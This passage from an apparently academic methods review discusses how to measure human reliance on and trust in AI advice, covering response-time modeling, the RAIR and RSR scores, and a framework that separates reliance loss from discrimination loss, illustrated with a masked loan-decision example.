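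Response times can provide some of this extra information. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 46 people looked at X-rays of limbs and accepted or rejected advice on whether a bone was broken. The screen attributed the advice to either an AI or other participants. People accepted the advice equally often whichever source the screen named, but took 90 milliseconds longer when it named the AI.

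van Maanen and colleagues explained this with an evidence-accumulation model, in which people gather evidence for each answer until one reaches a threshold. The model fitted best if people gathered evidence equally fast in both conditions but set a higher threshold for advice from the AI. They seem to have been more cautious about it, and acceptance rates alone would have missed this. The same pattern appeared in another experiment, in which the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists.

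In a masking study, a model of this kind might help separate weak evidence, which should make people gather evidence more slowly, from low effort, which should lower the threshold. But greater caution could reflect distrust of the AI or just unfamiliarity with it, so response times don't measure trust directly.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Many studies go beyond the switch rate and score whether people switch at the right times. The two most common scores come from a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions:

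- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person changes to the right answer, among those where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, among those where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) used both scores and restricted them to cases where the person and the AI disagreed, because other cases don't clearly show whether the person relied on the AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares these scores with a classification that also labels the cases they leave out. For example, a person who starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer from the AI and ends up with the right one shows "beneficial under-reliance". Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed,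 ten took the approach behind RAIR and RSR, ten took the traditional one and two used the broader classification.

Masking changes both scores even if people go on weighing the evidence correctly. In the 80/60/75 example, a participant with *a* = *b* = 1 who can't tell which particular loans the AI gets wrong would have these results per 100 loans:

| | Income visible | Income hidden |
|---|---|---|
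| First answer wrong, AI right | 15 loans | 30 loans |
| First answer right, AI wrong | 20 loans | 15 loans |
| Switch rate | 43% | 67% |
| RAIR | 43% | 67% |
| RSR | 57% | 33% |

With the income hidden, this participant switches more often. That raises RAIR and lowers RSR unless people also choose more carefully when to switch, and a researcher could misread it as the participant getting better at accepting good advice and worse at resisting bad advice. The mask also changes which cases count towards each score. With 20 masked loans per person, RSR would depend on about three of them.

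In a yes/no task, adding the two scores together partly solves this problem. If people switch equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, RAIR and RSR add up to 100%, as they do in both columns. A total above 100% means they switch more often when the advice is right. In their used-car study, Mishra and colleagues also tested whether people could tell right advice from wrong, by comparing how explanations affected agreement with each.

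Perfect scores may also be impossible, although *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes 100% on both RAIR and RSR as the optimum. In the example where a quarter of the masked files are clear, the best possible strategy is to switch only on the unclear files, which gives a RAIR of 94% and an RSR of only 38%. A researcher who took the 38% as overreliance would be criticising people for making the best possible decisions with the information they had.

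### How much people rely and how well they choose

In their 2024 framework, Guo and colleagues separate two mistakes that these scores combine. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, and they may follow it on the wrong cases. To measure each mistake, the framework compares the participant with two ideal decision-makers, who both choose between the participant's answer and the AI's on each case. The first can choose freely, while the second must follow the AI exactly as often as the participant did.

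Suppose that, with a quarter of the masked files clear, a participant switches in 60% of disagreements but picks these at random:

| Decision-maker | Switch rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 83% | 78.75% |
| Ideal, limited to the participant's switch rate | 60% | 73.5% |
| Participant | 60% | 69% |

The 5.25-point gap between the first two rows is the reliance loss, which comes from switching too rarely. The 4.5-point gap between the last two is the discrimination loss, which comes from switching on the wrong loans. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case instead of always following the AI. Always following the AI gives 75%, so the most anyone could gain here is 3.75 points. The results are 1.4 and 1.2, so each loss is larger than the whole possible gain.

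Removing one loss without the other can be hard. If this participant raised their switch rate to the ideal 83% but still chose at random which loans to switch on, their accuracy would rise only to 72.5%, which is lower than if they followed the AI every time. The best switch rate can therefore depend on how well a person tells good advice from bad.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments, and it changed the interpretation of each. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from following it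 on the wrong questions.

In a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by overruling it, so the study was a poor test of complementary performance. People who knew the AI's accuracy did better than those who saw coloured highlights on the words behind its prediction. The two groups had a similar reliance loss, but knowing the accuracy reduced the discrimination loss.

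In a 2021 study by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some made a prediction before seeing the AI's advice, while others saw the advice from the start. Answering first brought people's overall reliance closer to the best level but made them slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. Asking for a first answer may therefore affect the reliance that a masking study is meant to measure.

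The ideal decision-maker in these comparisons probably performs too well, because Guo and colleagues calculated the benchmark from the same answers and outcomes they were judging. If every case is different, a decision-maker that learned from these data effectively knows every outcome in advance, which exaggerates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases to reduce this problem.

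The framework is useful for masking studies because the researcher recalculates the ideal switch rate for each condition. If a mask raises both the actual and the ideal rate by 20 points, participants have adjusted by the right amount on average. But the framework doesn't show why people fall short. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, people may follow the AI on the wrong cases because they misjudge either the AI or themselves. The same is true when they follow it too often or too rarely overall, so the researcher still needs to measure people's beliefs about both.

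### Can behaviour measure trust?

Researchers disagree about whether any measure of behaviour can show trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. It cites research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. On this view, a participant who is not shown income can follow the AI in every disagreement without trusting it much, because they trust their own answers even less.

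*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trusting and intending to rely on the AI followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so questionnaire scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Van Maanen and colleagues' experiment also suggests that trust and behaviour are only partly related, because people accepted advice from the AI and from other participants equally often but were more cautious about the AI's.

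The correlation probably understates how closely trust and reliance are related, because random error in either measure lowers it. For example, if real differences between people accounted for 80% of the variation in questionnaire scores and half of the variation in behaviour, the correlation without measurement error would be about 0.67. Even then, more than half of the variation in reliance would have other causes.

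Other researchers argue that questionnaires are no better. Tejeda and colleagues say that people's reports of their own trust are unreliable, and prefer to estimate reliance from decisions. Raees and Papangelis note that some researchers distinguish perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which they show by using a system. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* treats trust as one factor that drives people's decisions to rely on an AI, and Kong and colleagues used the word for the weight that people give to the AI's evidence. Measuring trust through behaviour has practical advantages, because behaviour directly affects the quality of decisions and researchers can score it without relying on people's insight into themselves.

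The weight *b* in the two-weight model may offer the best case for measuring trust through behaviour. If the researcher knows how accurate participants think their own judgments are, and has ruled out guesses about the gap and a loss of effort as explanations, a higher *b* under masking means participants give the same advice more weight than they did before. Calling that trust seems reasonable. A switch rate alone doesn't justify the word, because masking changes people's own evidence and often their confidence too.

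Adding a trust questionnaire to each condition takes little effort and can help to interpret the switch rate. If switching rises and trust scores stay the same, weaker evidence or self-doubt becomes a more likely explanation, provided the study is large enough to detect a modest change in the scores. If both rise, participants may have followed the AI because they trusted it more, or they may have based their trust ratings on how often they had followed it. Asking about trust after participants have seen the masked cases, but before they receive advice on them, would rule out the second possibility.
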